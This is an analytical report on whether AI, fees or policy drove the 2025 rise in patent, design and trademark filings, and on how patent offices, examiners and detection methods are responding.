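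China is also the most likely source of the fall of roughly 70,000 in designs. Chinese applicants filed 906,849 designs in 2024, or 57% of the world total, so a drop of about 8% in their filings would account for all of it. Designs worldwide fell 8.1% in 2014, the first fall in 20 years, and Managing IP's *Patent and trade mark filings rise, but design applications fall* reports that a sharp decrease in filings by Chinese residents caused this. Patents and trademarks grew that year while designs fell, as in 2025, without any influence from AI.

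The evidence for a repeat is mixed. The Chinese office received 750,863 design applications in 2025, about 97% of them from Chinese applicants. It also granted 3.6% more designs than in 2024, which would be surprising if applications had been falling steeply for long. International filings are too few to help answer the question. WIPO's *Hague Yearly Review 2026* (2026), which covers its international design system, shows filings rising 21.4% from China and 27.5% from the United States, but China's total was only 5,911 designs.

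New fees in 2025 probably contributed a little to the fall of 70,000 designs. In January, the United States raised its charge for filing, search and examination of a design from $1,020 to $1,300. The European Union changed its fees in May, making each extra design cheaper in small applications but more expensive in large ones. An application with 20 designs costs the same as before, while the fee for one with 40 rose from €4,325 to €5,225. But American applicants filed only 66,855 designs in 2024 and German applicants 70,212, so fees in those markets can explain only a small part of the fall.

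### How a fee cut and a cheap draft reinforce each other

Policy explains trademark filings and the level of filings in China and India well, but it explains the timing of the rise less well. India cut its fees in 2021, China has been withdrawing its incentives, and Japan had no policy change large enough to explain a 20% jump. Old incentives can keep filings growing, but only if someone can write the extra applications. If a university wants to file 42% more applications each year, it needs other help, because the number of Indian patent agents does not grow by 42% a year. Templates and junior staff can fill part of the gap, and by 2025 language models could too.

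National differences are also weaker evidence against AI as a cause than they appear. Applicants use a cheap drafting tool to file more only if they benefit from having more applications. A German engineering company with a fixed patent budget may use AI to write better claims, while an Indian university that earns ranking marks for every published application may use the same tool to file hundreds more. AI could then be a cause of the growth in India without visibly affecting the number of filings in Germany.

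An example shows how strongly the fee cut and AI drafting can combine. Suppose an Indian university spends ₹1 million a year on patent applications. Official fees are ₹28,000 per application before the cut and ₹5,600 after it. A patent agent charges ₹30,000 for a draft, while an AI draft with a quick human check costs ₹5,000.

| | Cost of one application | Applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old fees, patent agent | ₹58,000 | 17 |
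| Reduced fees, patent agent | ₹35,600 | 28 |
| Old fees, AI draft | ₹33,000 | 30 |
| Reduced fees, AI draft | ₹10,600 | 94 |

The fee cut alone adds 11 applications and AI alone adds 13, but together they add 77. There is no correct way to divide the 77 between them. Counting the fee cut first leaves 66 for AI, while counting AI first leaves 64 for the fee cut. The drafting prices are invented, and a real university would eventually run out of ideas or staff, but the same problem arises wherever official fees and drafting are each a large part of the cost.

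India cut its fees in 2021. If AI drafting then spread through universities in 2024 and 2025, filings would have jumped in those years, but the jump would have been much smaller without the fee cut. Analysts could therefore credit either AI or the government, depending on whether they looked only at when filings rose or only at which applicants filed more.

That combination is absent in Japan, where fees did not fall and universities do not dominate filing. The rise there came either from a small number of companies filing in bulk or from a great many filing somewhat more at the same time. In both cases, AI could be involved as the subject of the applications or as the means of writing them, but so could a change in corporate strategy that is not yet public.

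## Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

All four explanations can account for a record number of applications, but they imply different patterns in who files, where they file, and what happens to the applications afterwards. For example, a company with a valuable invention usually wants to protect it abroad, while a university filing to improve its ranking has no reason to pay for foreign protection. The table shows the evidence to expect if each explanation were the main cause of the growth.

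| Evidence | Patents on AI | AI helps people invent | AI makes applications cheap | Policy and business conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | Growth follows AI investment | Growth builds over several years | Growth can jump within a year | Growth follows fees, subsidies and the economy |
| Route | Home and abroad | Home and abroad | Mostly home | Mostly home where filing earns rewards |
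| Type of right | Mainly patents | Patents first, then brands and designs for new products | All three, designs most easily | Each right follows its own rules |
| Applicants | Technology companies and heavy users of AI | Organisations with researchers | Small, first-time and self-filing applicants, plus bulk filers | Whoever the incentive targets |
| Text | More AI terms | Little change in style | AI writing habits, longer and more uniform text | No change |
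| Quality | About as usual | As usual or better | More refusals and withdrawals | Worse where filing itself earns rewards |

Filing incentives and cheap drafting lead to almost the same predictions about the route and quality of applications. Only the text of the applications clearly distinguishes the two explanations, and text is the evidence least studied for patents.

### Growth in earlier years

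The next table combines WIPO's long-run series for all patent applications with the PCT series in WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026). The table has a gap in 2017 because China changed its counting method that year.

| Year | All patent applications | PCT applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +8.0% | +11.0% |
| 2012 | +9.2% | +7.1% |
| 2013 | +8.8% | +5.1% |
| 2014 | +4.5% | +4.4% |
| 2015 | +7.7% | +1.4% |
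| 2016 | +8.3% | +7.2% |
| 2017 | no figure | +4.6% |
| 2018 | +5.2% | +3.8% |
| 2019 | –3.0% | +5.0% |
| 2020 | +1.5% | +3.6% |
| 2021 | +3.6% | +0.8% |
| 2022 | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| 2023 | +2.8% | –1.9% |
| 2024 | +4.9% | +0.5% |
| 2025 | +6% | +0.7% |

A 6% rise in patent applications doesn't require AI. Applications grew faster than that in every year from 2010 to 2013, and again in 2015 and 2016. They grew 5.2% in 2018, when no language model could draft a usable patent claim.

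Growth in filings that looks ordinary could still have a new cause. Chinese local governments paid people to file during the earlier boom but have since withdrawn those subsidies. If another source of growth replaced them, the total might not show the change.

The number of extra applications to explain depends on the baseline. The estimate of about 40,000 assumes that growth would otherwise have matched 2024's, but 2024 is a doubtful baseline for measuring the effect of AI because attorneys already had GPT-4 by then. Compared with the 2020 to 2024 average of 2.9%, the excess is about three percentage points, or 115,000 applications, though that average is also a problematic baseline because it includes the pandemic.

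The pattern of recent growth supports the AI explanation more than its size does. Growth has sped up every year since 2022, from 1.6% to 2.8%, 4.9% and 6%, roughly as one would expect as more applicants took up AI tools. But a recovery from a weak 2022 would look the same, and four figures are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The United States is a useful comparison because its attorneys had early access to the best models. The USPTO (2026) told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in the financial year to September 2025, up 2%. That period includes the last months before the January 2025 fee increase, when some applicants may have rushed to file. The USPTO figure is a better guide than IFI CLAIMS's 9% fall because the office counts applications when they arrive. Growth of 2% is small, so if cheap drafting raised filings sharply in 2025, it did so mainly outside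 the United States.

### Applications at home and abroad

PCT applications rose by only 0.7% in 2025, although Tang called AI "the latest engine of this growth" when WIPO released the figures, according to the *WIPO report on filings in 2025*. Using the PCT makes sense for applicants who expect to spend a lot on patents in several countries, so the small rise suggests that most of the year's extra applications were cheap domestic ones. That would fit filing incentives or AI drafting better than a wave of valuable inventions.

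However, the comparison mixes two years, because applicants can wait up to 12 months after filing at home before filing a PCT application. Most PCT applications in 2025 therefore follow first filings made in 2024, and most of the inventions in 2025's extra domestic applications would not appear in the PCT total until 2026.

One way round this is to compare PCT applications in 2025 with domestic applications in 2024. WIPO calculates this ratio for each country:

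- 0.23 for Japan
- 0.21 for the United States
- 0.13 for South Korea
- 0.05 for India
- 0.04 for China

Applicants in China, India, South Korea and Japan filed about 177,000 more applications in 2024 than in 2023. At each country's usual ratio of PCT applications to total applications, that increase would have led to nearly 9,000 more PCT applications in 2025. The four countries' PCT filings rose by about 2,900. Excluding India, the expected increase is about 8,100 and the actual increase 4,400. The extra applications of 2024 therefore seem to have been less likely than average to go abroad, even after allowing for the delay. The estimate is crude, because some of the 177,000 were already foreign filings and companies may have cut their international budgets for other reasons.

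By the same method, the extra applications that these four countries filed in 2025 would add about 19,000 PCT applications in 2026 at the usual ratios, more than half of them from Japan. That would be a rise of 7%. If the PCT total again grows by only about 1%, the 2025 record will look like a record in domestic filing alone. WIPO published the 2025 total in March 2026, so the 2026 total should appear around March 2027.

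The contrast is sharpest for India, whose applicants filed 37.5% more patent applications in 2025 but 32.4% fewer PCT applications, down from 4,543 to 3,070. Jio Platforms, an Indian telecommunications and technology company, may have caused part of the PCT decline. Its published PCT applications rose from 87 in 2024 to 1,058 in 2025, and it probably filed many of the 1,058 in 2024, raising that year's total. But India's PCT total for 2025 was also 17% below its total for 2023, before any such surge in filings.

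Single companies matter this much because the PCT total is barely changing. Published PCT applications rose by about 1,000 in 2025, and Huawei's alone rose by 923. Microsoft's fell by 683, more than half, during an AI boom.

Wide gaps between domestic and international growth have also occurred before, and the gap was larger in 2015 than in 2025. In 2019 it reversed, with PCT applications up 5% while the world total fell because Chinese residents filed less at home. Changes in Chinese domestic filing can therefore open or close the gap even if AI has no effect. But the gap has now stayed above four percentage points for three years in a row, which is new.

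Applicants can also file abroad directly, without using the PCT. About 53% of non-resident applications came through the PCT in 2024, down 2.3 percentage points, while WIPO found that total non-resident applications were flat. That implies direct foreign filings rose by about 5%, so PCT figures make foreign filing look a little weaker than it was. Domestic applications still did much better than non-resident ones, growing 6.8% in 2024, their fastest rate since 2016.

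European filings support the same conclusion. In Managing IP's *Is AI creating a bottleneck in the biotechnological and pharma fields?*, a patent attorney looked for an AI-driven surge at the European Patent Office, where applications are expensive and many repeat an earlier one filed elsewhere. The attorney found no significant increase in total applications between 2020 and 2025, although Chinese applicants filed considerably more. Any surge either had not reached the totals or was confined to particular fields.

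### Designs and trademarks

Image generators became widely available in 2022. Design filings grew 2.8% in 2023, according to Chronicle India's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2024*, a summary of an earlier WIPO survey. They grew 2.2% in 2024 and fell 4.3% in 2025, when the generators were much better. If easier image-making were an important influence on filings, one would expect growth to rise as the generators improved.

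Registration fees explain some of this, and a fall in Chinese filings could also hide an increase elsewhere.

WIPO's international design system provides a cleaner test because it excludes Chinese domestic filings. WIPO reported that applications through the system rose 9.4% in 2025, to 10,344, and the designs they contained rose 5.2%, to a record 28,588. If applicants were using image generators to produce more variants, the number of designs per application should have risen, but on those figures the average fell slightly, from about 2.9 to 2.8. More companies may have used AI to produce a first design worth protecting, but the figures can't confirm that.

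Trademark filings offer a way to separate the effect of AI from that of the economy. In November 2026 the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO) published a study finding that EU trademark filings and GDP growth are cointegrated, as Brachmann (2026) reports in *EUIPO Research Paper Shows EU Trademark Filings Cointegrated with GDP Growth, Recession*. This means that they keep returning to a stable long-run relationship, even though each may drift a long way over time. A model based on that relationship can predict how many trademarks businesses would file in a given economy. If actual filings rose above the prediction from 2023 onwards and stayed there, cheap AI help would be a plausible cause.

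Trademark filings worldwide show no obvious excess growth for AI to explain. Xinhua reported that filings in 2025 were 5.4% above their pre-pandemic level, while the world economy grew by well over 10% in that time. Filings need not grow as fast as output, and a relationship found in the European Union may not hold in China, where applicants file nearly half of the world's trademark classes. Still, anyone who argues that AI has caused a boom in trademark filings would have to show that filings would have been even weaker without it.

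### Who is applying

If AI substantially lowers the cost of applying, filings should rise most among people who previously could not afford attorneys, such as lone inventors and new businesses, since large companies could always pay for them. The best evidence would be yearly counts of self-filed applications and applications from first-time filers since 2022, but patent offices rarely publish these.

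The PCT figures separate businesses from individuals, and they show no shift toward individuals. Businesses filed 87.6% of the PCT applications published in 2022 and 89.6% of those published in 2025. Their share was already rising before ChatGPT, but it has risen faster since. Individuals accounted for 3.5% in 2025. This is weak evidence about self-filers, though, because a PCT application costs thousands of dollars in official fees, which AI does not reduce. An individual inventor using a chatbot is much more likely to file only in their own country.

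American records should be more useful, because the USPTO sorts applicants into three groups for its fees. Small entities, which include businesses with fewer than 500 employees, universities and independent inventors, get 60% off most fees. Micro entities get 80% off. To qualify by the usual route, they must have a limited income and no inventor named on more than four earlier applications, so they are a fair stand-in for low-income, inexperienced applicants. If AI drafting brought new people into the system, micro entity applications should have grown faster from 2023 than applications from the other two groups.

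Even a clear jump could also be explained by lower fees, which reached the same applicants at almost the same time as AI tools. At the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a new American law raised the small entity discount from 50% to 60% and the micro entity discount from 75% to 80%.

Some applicants also claim a discount they are not entitled to. According to the USPTO's *Reminder* on fee status, the office has begun fining applicants who claim the wrong status and cannot show that it was an honest mistake. This enforcement could reduce the number of recorded micro entities without any change in who applies. A heavy user of AI would also lose micro entity status after a few applications, because of the limit on earlier filings.

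A better test would compare trends in self-filed applications, which name no attorney, with trends in applications from small businesses that have attorneys and pay the same fees. The fee cut would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be more likely to come from AI. But the attorney information becomes public only when the application does, so the comparison for 2025 will not be complete until the middle of 2027.

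### Signs of AI in the text

Language models use certain words more often than people do. When enough people write with these models, those words become more common across a body of text, and researchers can use the increase to estimate how much of the text is AI-written without classifying individual documents.

Suppose that before ChatGPT the word "seamlessly" was becoming slightly more common in patent abstracts, and that the trend predicts it in 5% of them in 2025. If researchers find it in 17%, AI use presumably accounts for the difference, so people used AI on at least 12% of the abstracts.

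In symbols, let *p* be the share of documents that contain the word and *q* the share that the earlier trend predicts. Let *s* be the unknown share written with AI, and *r* the share of those that contain the word. Then

*p* = (1 – *s*)*q* + *sr*, which gives *p* – *q* = *s*(*r* – *q*).

Because *r* – *q* cannot be more than 1, *s* must be at least *p* – *q*. The true share can be far higher. If AI-assisted abstracts contain "seamlessly" 30% of the time, the 12-point excess makes *s* 0.12 ÷ 0.25, or 48%. Counting abstracts that contain any of several marker words brings the minimum closer to the true share, as long as the words were rare before.

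Researchers have used the method mostly on scientific papers. According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Kobak and colleagues examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) put the share of civil engineering abstracts at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found excess AI vocabulary in 89% of full biomedical papers by the end of 2025. This figure is higher partly because full papers are longer than abstracts. A paper counts even if AI was used for only one paragraph, and a longer text has more paragraphs where that could happen.

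Patent applications are long too, so a study of their full text could be very revealing. No such estimate for patents filed in 2025 seems to have come out by early December 2026. If engineers and their attorneys used AI about as much as researchers did for engineering abstracts, the share would be around a quarter. They may well have used it less, because unfiled inventions are secret.

The two closest studies compare known human text with known AI text. *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts written by human* (2026) looked for statistical differences between 500 abstracts from Taiwanese applications filed in 2020, before ChatGPT, and abstracts that ChatGPT generated. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) tested several language models and found more repetitive, formulaic phrasing in their abstracts than in the originals. The length of the generated abstracts also followed the length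 of the claims more closely. Studies like these can identify markers of AI writing to search for, but they can't show what share of real applications contain it. Attorneys also edit real drafts, which removes some of the markers.

Several things could throw off an estimate for patents:

- **Changing habits.** Geng and Trotta found that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less common while others kept rising, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). They put this down to people editing and adapting. A word list from 2023 would miss much of the AI writing in 2025.
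- **Changing subjects.** Words such as "prompt" and "agent" become more common when more inventions are about AI, whoever writes the application. Researchers need words of style, and should compare applications within the same technical field.
- **Translation.** Nearly half of the world's applications are in Chinese, and many researchers would read them in machine translation. A change of translation software could look like a change in drafting.
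- **Ordinary drift.** Vocabulary changes without AI. Topaz and Bahl object that a shift in words is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) responds by running the same calculation on years before language models, when the true answer was zero. Whatever excess appears in those years gives an idea of the error.

The Korean study is also encouraging because it adapts the method to another language, and for patents the original Chinese and Japanese texts matter more than the English ones.

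A high share of AI writing would still not prove that AI raised the number of applications. An attorney who drafts the same 50 applications a year with AI leaves many marker words in them without increasing WIPO's total. Researchers would have to check whether applicants whose style changed most also increased their filings most, compared with similar applicants whose style did not change. For example, if Indian universities' applications showed no more AI vocabulary than those of German engineering companies, the ranking marks would explain India's growth much better than cheap drafting would.

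### Length, claims and outcomes

Application length is easy to measure once the texts are public. AI should make descriptions longer, because extra pages take almost no effort to write with it. Abstracts are less useful, since US rules limit them to about 150 words. The number of claims should rise less than the length, because the USPTO charges extra for each claim after the twentieth. A growing share of applications with exactly 20 claims would be a good sign that drafting had become easier but fees still limited the number of claims.

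Grant rates are harder to interpret. If AI lets people file for ideas they would once have dropped, patent offices should refuse more applications and applicants should abandon more. If AI is helping people invent, the rates should hold steady. But AI can also improve the wording of claims, which raises the chance of a grant. Examiners with better search tools will find more reasons to refuse, which could cancel out that effect.

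A change in who applies would also move the average allowance rate. Among American applications that were either granted or abandoned in January 2026, large entities received patents at twice the rate of micro entities, according to Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026), an analysis on a patent law blog. If the rates were 80% for large entities, 60% for small ones and 40% for micro entities, and the groups made up 70%, 25% and 5% of applications, the overall rate would be 73%. If the micro share then doubled to 10% and the large share dropped to 65%, the overall rate would fall to 71%, even though each group's rate had stayed the same. Researchers should therefore compare rates within each group.

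Countries differ even more. WIPO reports that in 2024 China's office refused 29.6% of the applications it processed, South Korea's 23.7% and Japan's 22.9%. Applicants withdrew or abandoned 55.1% of those processed in the United Kingdom, while 99% of those in Australia ended in a grant. WIPO warns against treating these shares as grant rates, partly because a refusal is not always final. The shares are useful mainly as a baseline for each country. Most of the applications date from before 2024, so few of them can have involved much AI drafting.

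The first useful sign for 2025's applications is whether applicants pay to file abroad, which they must mostly decide by the end of 2026. Length and claim counts will follow in mid-2027, when the last 2025 applications become public. Applicants who give up before publication usually leave no public text, so the published applications will be slightly better on average than all those filed.

Examination takes longer. The USPTO had 776,995 unexamined applications in April 2026 (USPTO, 2026), more than a year and a half of new filings at the 2025 rate. Many applications from 2025 will get their first response in 2027 and a final decision a year or more after that. In Japan, which had the most surprising increase, applicants who filed in December 2025 have until December 2028 to decide whether to request examination.

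## What more filings mean for patent and trademark offices

Examiners can spend as long refusing a bad application as granting a good one. How an office should respond to a surge in filings depends on the cause. If companies are inventing more, the office needs more examiners. If most of the new inventions concern AI, it needs examiners who understand AI, because a battery chemist can't easily take over applications on neural networks. But if applicants are seeking rights they don't much want, because drafting is cheap or a university ranking rewards filing, higher fees or a better-designed ranking would help more than hiring.

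### How a backlog grows

An office's backlog at the end of a year is the backlog at the start, plus the applications it received, minus those it decided. If an office receives and decides 100,000 applications a year and has 150,000 waiting, a new application waits about 18 months. Now suppose applications grow by 6% a year, the rate WIPO (2026) reported worldwide, while the office keeps deciding 100,000.

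| Year | Received | Decided | Backlog at year end | Wait for a new application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 18 months |
| 1 | 106,000 | 100,000 | 156,000 | 19 months |
| 2 | 112,360 | 100,000 | 168,360 | 20 months |
| 3 | 119,102 | 100,000 | 187,462 | 22 months |
| 4 | 126,248 | 100,000 | 213,709 | 26 months |
| 5 | 133,823 | 100,000 | 247,532 | 30 months |

Applications rise by 34% over the five years, but the backlog rises by 65% because each year's shortfall adds to the earlier ones. Even if growth stopped after year 5, the office would fall behind by about 34,000 applications a year. But if examiners decided 3% more applications each year, the backlog would reach only about 201,000 and the wait about 21 months.

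The example assumes that every application reaches an examiner. In Japan, where applicants don't have to request examination when they file, a company could file thousands of applications and add little to the queue. Weak applications take up more of examiners' time in the United States, where applicants normally pay for examination when they file.

### Waiting times in practice

The USPTO's backlog of unexamined applications grew 45%, from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to its *2025 Agency Financial Report*. The number of new applications was nearly flat over that period, so the backlog grew mainly because the office decided too few applications, not because of a surge in AI-written ones.

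The backlog has since fallen, to about 756,000 applications in August 2026, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The USPTO required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. GAO doubts that this can last. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and unless it falls, the office is unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 applications before 2031.

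The office is also behind on a nearer target. The USPTO's director told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026) that the office aimed to cut its backlog by 100,000 in a year, to about 688,000 by the end of September 2026. By August the backlog had fallen by only about 32,000.

Applicants have been waiting longer even though the backlog is shrinking. The average time to a first response rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026, and the time to a final decision from 26.2 to 27.9 months. Squires attributes this to a push to clear the oldest applications, which raise the average when examiners reach them. Some of the work may also have moved to requests to continue examining an application after a final rejection, which do not count as unexamined applications. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*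 reports that these requests have risen sharply, partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster.

China's patent office receives about three times as many applications as the USPTO, yet it reported an average examination time of 15.5 months for 2024. Japan's office usually sends a first response nine or ten months after an applicant requests examination. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones because the offices start counting at different points, but they suggest that an office's capacity affects waiting times at least as much as the number of applications does.

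The US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) handling of trademarks is the best example of an office coping with growth. Applicants filed more than 824,000 classes in the financial year to September 2025, up 7.4%, but the backlog of unexamined classes fell by over 90,000 to 346,378, according to the USPTO's *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000* (2025). Filings rose another 7% in the following six months, while the wait for a first response fell from 5.6 to 4.45 months, according to its *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026).

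### Wider access or more weak applications

People who welcome AI in filing are mostly thinking of those the system has left out. An inventor in a poor country may have a good idea but no money for an attorney, and may not be able to read the Chinese and Japanese documents a proper search would turn up. AI can help with both problems. In their view, a rush of first-time applicants is a success even if many fail, just as a country that makes it easy to start a business should expect more failed businesses.

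Some of the clearest evidence that new people are applying comes from Australia. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), by the patent specialist Mark Summerfield, counts provisional applications. These cost A$100 and reserve a filing date for a year, but the office does not examine them. Self-represented applicants filed 2,563 in the first ten months of 2025, compared with 993 in the same months of 2024 and an average of 934 over the previous five years. Attorneys filed 2,416, slightly fewer than in 2024.

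Most of the self-filers seem to be new. The applicants included 1,121 people and 349 companies that had not appeared on any Australian application since 2010. Attorneys lost little business, so most of the newcomers probably would not have hired one. Summerfield can think of no plausible explanation except generative AI. He didn't find out how the applicants wrote their applications, but a sudden jump after years of stable numbers is hard to explain otherwise.

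Summerfield thinks the result will be bad for most people who use AI to draft their own applications. A language model can turn a list of parts into a respectable-looking claim, but a beginner may not notice that the description is inadequate until an examiner objects. By then, it can't be fixed without losing the original filing date. In 2017, Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to no further action. One person filed 48 in 2025, for which the fees alone would be A$4,800.

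The surge has placed little burden on examiners so far. If, as before, only 10% of the extra provisional applications lead to full ones, examiners will receive about 160 more. Self-filed full applications rose by 186 in the first ten months of 2025, while the total fell by more than 2,300, to 22,420. The Australian figures therefore support the view that AI is bringing in new applicants, but not that these applicants explain growth in full patent applications. No comparable count supports Summerfield's guess that the USPTO is receiving tens of thousands of such applications.

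Summerfield worries more about sophisticated companies, which could file many applications on variations of one invention. These companies can afford the fees and have attorneys to fix the drafts, so their applications would be more likely to reach an examiner and obstruct competitors.

Trademark registers can become crowded even if most applications fail. In the United States, a business can apply for a name it hasn't used yet if it genuinely intends to use it. An earlier application can hold up a later one for a similar name, and the first applicant can get up to three years after the office approves the application to prove use. An applicant who submits 50 AI-generated names and uses one can therefore keep other businesses waiting for the other 49.

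Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* reports that the share of trademark applications filed on an intent-to-use basis has risen over the past two years. Attorneys suspect that AI tools are contributing, along with colleagues who file many applications at once to see which succeed. Either practice can occur without the other, and clients could also be planning more products. The American register had a problem with bad applications well before ChatGPT, and Squires dates the rise in suspicious filings from China to 2018.

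### Machine-written prior art

AI-generated text can also stop other people from getting patents, even if it is never filed as an application. Under patent law, examiners can generally cite prior art whether or not a person wrote it. The artist Alexander Reben tried to exploit this in 2016 with All Prior Art, a project that used software to recombine text from patents and publish the results. Most of the output was nonsense, but someone could now use a language model to publish millions of readable variations.

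Suppose one of these documents describes the self-watering plant pot with a moisture sensor. An engineer who later invents the same pot could lose the patent because of it, even if nobody had read it. US law counts the document only if a specialist making a reasonable effort could have found it. To show that an invention is not new, the document must also teach a specialist how to make it, but examiners presume that a publication does so unless the applicant shows otherwise.

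This makes the danger greatest for simple inventions. A specialist can build the plant pot from a one-sentence description. A list of a million possible drug molecules that doesn't explain how to make most of them should be less of an obstacle to a chemist seeking a patent. However, an examiner can also combine documents to argue that an invention was obvious, and can then rely on the information a document contains even if its instructions are inadequate.

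Machine-written prior art would also block weak patents. Companies already publish ideas they don't want to patent so that competitors can't patent them, and AI makes this cheaper. If a model can list every routine variation on a plant pot, there is a good argument that none of them deserved a patent. The harm comes when the list includes a potentially valuable idea that nobody will pay to develop without a patent.

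In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public how AI-generated material should affect prior art and the standard for obviousness. An advisory committee to Japan's patent office has also considered whether such material should count against later inventors. Ordinary patent applications also become prior art once an office publishes them, even if the applicant later abandons them. SoftBank's thousands of applications may therefore block other companies from patenting the same ideas, even if SoftBank never gets the patents. Fear of being blocked could lead companies to file more applications, because the surest defence is to apply before someone else uses software to generate and publish the idea.

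### Rules on AI-written and mass-produced applications

China has the strictest rules. In 2017 its patent office classed it as abnormal to file multiple applications for product shapes, patterns or colours generated randomly by computer. Rules in force since 20 January 2024 extend this to any patent application whose content is mainly generated randomly by computer. They also cover fabricated inventions and applications that clearly go beyond what the applicant could have researched.

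These rules are binding. The office can refuse applications that break them, withdraw fee discounts and publish the applicants' names, and authorities can recover subsidies. An attorney who uses a chatbot to describe an engineer's real invention should be safe from these penalties. Someone who asks an image generator for 500 lamp designs and files them all risks being penalized, although it is debatable whether a model's output counts as "random".

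The rules could also affect WIPO's figures. Chinese applicants file more than half of the world's designs, and the rules penalise the bulk filing that image generators make easy. This may be one reason better image generators have not produced a surge in design filings. The Chinese office can also subtract abnormal applications from its filing statistics, so stricter enforcement could lower the reported count even if people file as much as before.

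In the United States, USPTO guidance of 11 April 2024 allows applicants and attorneys to use AI, generally without having to disclose it. But under existing regulations, anyone who submits a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and the USPTO warns that trusting an AI tool's output does not meet this requirement. It also warns trademark applicants against submitting AI-generated pictures as proof that they are using a name. The guidance created no new duties, but attorneys who break the underlying regulations can face discipline.

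The USPTO has begun to enforce them. On 27 August 2026 it posted an order publicly reprimanding a California patent attorney for submitting a chart with citations that generative AI had invented, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026). The chart interpreted the claims of a patent in a lawsuit, and the false citations were to the patent's own records, which anyone could have checked. A reprimand is a mild penalty, and the case did not involve a new application. A false citation is also much easier to prove than a failure to think carefully about 40 pages of plausible description.

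In 2025, the USPTO set up a unit to deal with patent fraud. The unit targets, among others, people who file large numbers of applications without paying the fees or intending to pursue them. An application can receive a serial number before the applicant pays, so these people may inflate filing counts at almost no cost. Squires did not say how many of these applications the office had received or whether AI wrote them.

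The European Patent Office takes a similar position to the American one. Its 2025 examination guidelines make applicants and their representatives responsible for what they submit, whether or not they used AI. The guidelines direct examiners but do not bind the office's boards of appeal. India issued guidelines in July 2025, but they cover which computer-related inventions, including AI inventions, qualify for patents, so they do little about AI-written applications on other subjects.

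Detecting AI writing would be difficult and not very useful, since a careful attorney may use the same model as a careless beginner without wasting an examiner's time. Fees and quality checks are better tools because they don't require detection and also work against bad applications that people wrote themselves.

### AI tools for examiners

The USPTO has used AI to classify patent applications since 2021, and in 2022 it introduced Similarity Search, which finds earlier documents that resemble an application's text. Since July 2025, examiners have had to use AI search tools on every application.

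Searching is a promising place for AI to save examiners time. Suppose an examiner spends 20 hours on an application, eight of them searching. If AI halved the search time, the examiner could finish 25% more applications, enough to keep up with almost four years of 6% annual growth in applications. The saving would shrink if the examiner had to read many irrelevant results, or if better results led to more objections to write up.

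Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025) describes an earlier audit that found that nearly half of examiners were dissatisfied with their search tools and that the AI tools then available made examination take longer. The USPTO made the tools mandatory about three months after the audit came out. It released three improved versions of Similarity Search in February 2026, so the complaints may be out of date, but Squires gave no figures for time saved. He did report that examiners now cite foreign documents more often, which could plausibly improve patent quality.

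From October 2025, a pilot programme at the US patent office let applicants request an AI search that listed up to ten similar documents before an examiner began work. Applicants could then decide whether to amend or abandon their applications, which could shorten the queue if people with weak applications gave up early. But by 16 April 2026 the office had received only 169 requests and granted 76, in a programme with room for 3,200, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). One attorney told the site that three of the ten documents on a list were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". That is one person's experience, but the low take-up suggests that few applicants saw much value in the lists, even after the office dropped the $450 fee in March.

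Borella (2025) proposes making an AI search free and automatic for every new application. The applicant would get a report within a few weeks, without any formal rejection. This would reach the inexperienced applicants who most need a warning and are least likely to volunteer for a pilot. If 10% of applicants withdrew, that would offset a little under two years of 6% growth in filings. But bad search results might lead a beginner to abandon a good invention over an irrelevant document.

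Such experiments may be hard to learn from. In April 2025, GAO found that the USPTO had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilot programmes in a way that could inform decisions about expanding them.

Examiners are also starting to use generative AI. *AI Use at the USPTO*, by the law firm OBWB, describes a USPTO tool called SCOUT that lets examiners use language models to summarise an application. Features that look for problems such as an inadequate description were available only to administrative staff. The firm also reports anecdotal evidence of a rise in rejections that combine five or more earlier documents, which could mean that examiners rely too heavily on AI search results.

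AI has clearer benefits in trademark work, but it does not explain all of the improvement in waiting times. A tool introduced in early 2026 assigns classes and search codes to new applications. Squires told Congress that in testing it assigned codes in minutes or seconds, whereas applications had previously waited over five months for them. The large fall in the trademark backlog came in the year to September 2025, before the tool was introduced. Better forms, new fees, hiring and bonuses all contributed, and Squires also credits other automation and AI without separating their effects.

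The evidence on designs has the same weakness. The USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) reports that American design examiners cut their backlog from over 86,453 applications in January 2025 to 62,166 in May 2026, and now use an AI image search tool called DesignVision in every search. The office introduced the tool partway through that period, and there is no comparison with examiners working without it to separate its effect from that of other changes. Trademarks show that an office can keep up with 7% growth, but it is not yet proven that AI search saves patent examiners any time.

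### The WIPO forum in November 2026

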